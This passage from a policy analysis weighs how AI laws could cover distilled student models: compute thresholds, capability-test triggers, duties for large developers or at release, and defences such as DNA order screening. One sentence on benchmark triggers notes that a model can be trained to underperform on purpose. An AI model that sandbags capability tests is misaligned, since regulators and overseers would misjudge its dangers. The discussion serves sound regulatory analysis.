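Critics often say that thresholds encourage developers to build small, efficient models to escape regulation. Erben and colleagues write that thresholds inherently create "selective pressure" towards methods that need less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a similar argument by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, that a threshold rewards providers for getting under it even if they don't make their models less dangerous. The incentive is plausible, but neither work offers data showing that developers have responded to it.

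The timing suggests that developers have enough reason to distill models even when they aren't trying to avoid regulation. Researchers were distilling language models such as BERT years before any of these laws existed. DeepSeek released the models distilled from R1 more than six months before Europe's duties began and almost a year before California's. Small models are cheaper to run and fit on customers' own hardware, so developers would want them without any regulation. Leading developers also haven't used better methods to stay small. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models.

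A better test would look for models bunched just below 10^25 after August 2025, much as economists look for incomes bunched just below a tax threshold. Several leading Chinese models are below the threshold, between 3 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24, but a shortage of chips or money could explain that equally well. Z.ai increased the training compute of its GLM models by about half between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, which brought them closer to the threshold, and Moonshot may have crossed it with Kimi K3. These few cases are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that developers are determined to stay below the threshold.

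If thresholds push developers towards small models, lowering them would strengthen that incentive, and abolishing them would remove one motive among several. A developer's motive doesn't affect whether a student model is covered, however. The compute calculation for the R1 family is the same whether DeepSeek wanted to avoid regulation, save money or please its users.

### Capability tests as triggers

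A law could apply to any model that reaches a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, however its developer made it. This would cover a dangerous student model without anyone having to identify its teacher. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, combined this idea with a compute threshold. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That performance standard would have stayed fixed as training became more efficient. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of that year, so developers would have had no model to compare theirs with. Legislators replaced the wording before the governor vetoed the bill.

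Erben and colleagues list the main objections to benchmark triggers. Scores change with the wording of prompts, and a low score may mean only that testers didn't bring out an ability the model has. A developer can also train a model to do badly on purpose. Benchmarks also require a finished model, so they can't give the early warning that planned compute does.

Open models need to be tested after fine-tuning as well as in their released form, because users can fine-tune them. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the best example of such testing, but it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and few small developers could pay for anything similar. There are also too many models to test that thoroughly. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted over a million, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. A regulator could use a cheap automatic test to pick out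 a few for closer study. This would miss some models with hidden abilities or unusually low scores on the first test, but it would still catch more small models than compute thresholds, which miss all of them.

### Duties for large developers

Another approach is to regulate companies rather than models. The state laws already reserve their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, but only if they have trained a frontier model, and most of those duties concern that model. A broader law could make such a company assess every model it trains, including unreleased teachers and small students. The company could then no longer use the incognito route to avoid these duties, and a university group that fine-tunes a model would have no new duties.

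The law could also hold a large developer responsible for what others might make from its model. An early version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, would have required developers to explain how they tested whether a frontier model could be "used to create another foundation model" in a way that would produce critical risk. For a closed model, this requirement would give the developer a reason to hide reasoning traces and watch for bulk queries. The amended act replaced the original law's safety protocols with a framework taken from California's law.

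Revenue thresholds leave a gap because a dangerous student model can come from a small company, or from one that earns little from the models it gives away. Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Distillation widens this gap, since fine-tuning a good open model costs a few thousand dollars at most. Duties for large developers are therefore best suited to discovering dangers early and protecting closed teacher models. They offer much less control over students of models that anyone can download.

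### Duties at release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer prevent the model from spreading. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and notes that a model may need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. Controlling a dangerous model after its release would mean monitoring every machine that could run it.

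A law could therefore require anyone who publishes a new model to test it first for biological and cyber abilities, whatever its compute. European law currently instead gives open models below the systemic-risk threshold fewer duties than closed ones. The European Commission justifies this on the grounds that open models contribute to research and published weights provide transparency. These are good reasons to put fewer duties on harmless models, but they are unrelated to whether a model can help with a weapon.

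The burden would fall mainly on small developers. A safety researcher who publishes 80 deliberately flawed 2-billion-parameter models, as in the model-organism work described earlier, can't run a biosecurity study on each. Some developers would stop publishing, and others would upload from countries without the rule. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting models that do no better than existing open ones on a short screening test. But that would repeat the problem OpenAI's researchers identified, in which many small steps add up to a dangerous one.

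### Defences that work whatever the model

Some measures work without identifying the model. If suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers, they can stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence whether the instructions came from a regulated model, a distilled student or a textbook. The same is true of fixing software flaws before attackers use them. These measures don't require anyone to count training operations or prove that one model was distilled from another, and small developers have nothing to report.

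The main objection is that each defence covers only one route to harm. DNA screening does not prevent hacking, fraud, or the use of a pathogen taken from nature or a laboratory. It also needs nearly every supplier to take part, since a buyer refused by one company can try another. The costs fall on suppliers, hospitals and software users rather than on the developers whose models create the need. Even so, these are the only measures discussed here that would reduce the danger from a capable model that people have already downloaded.
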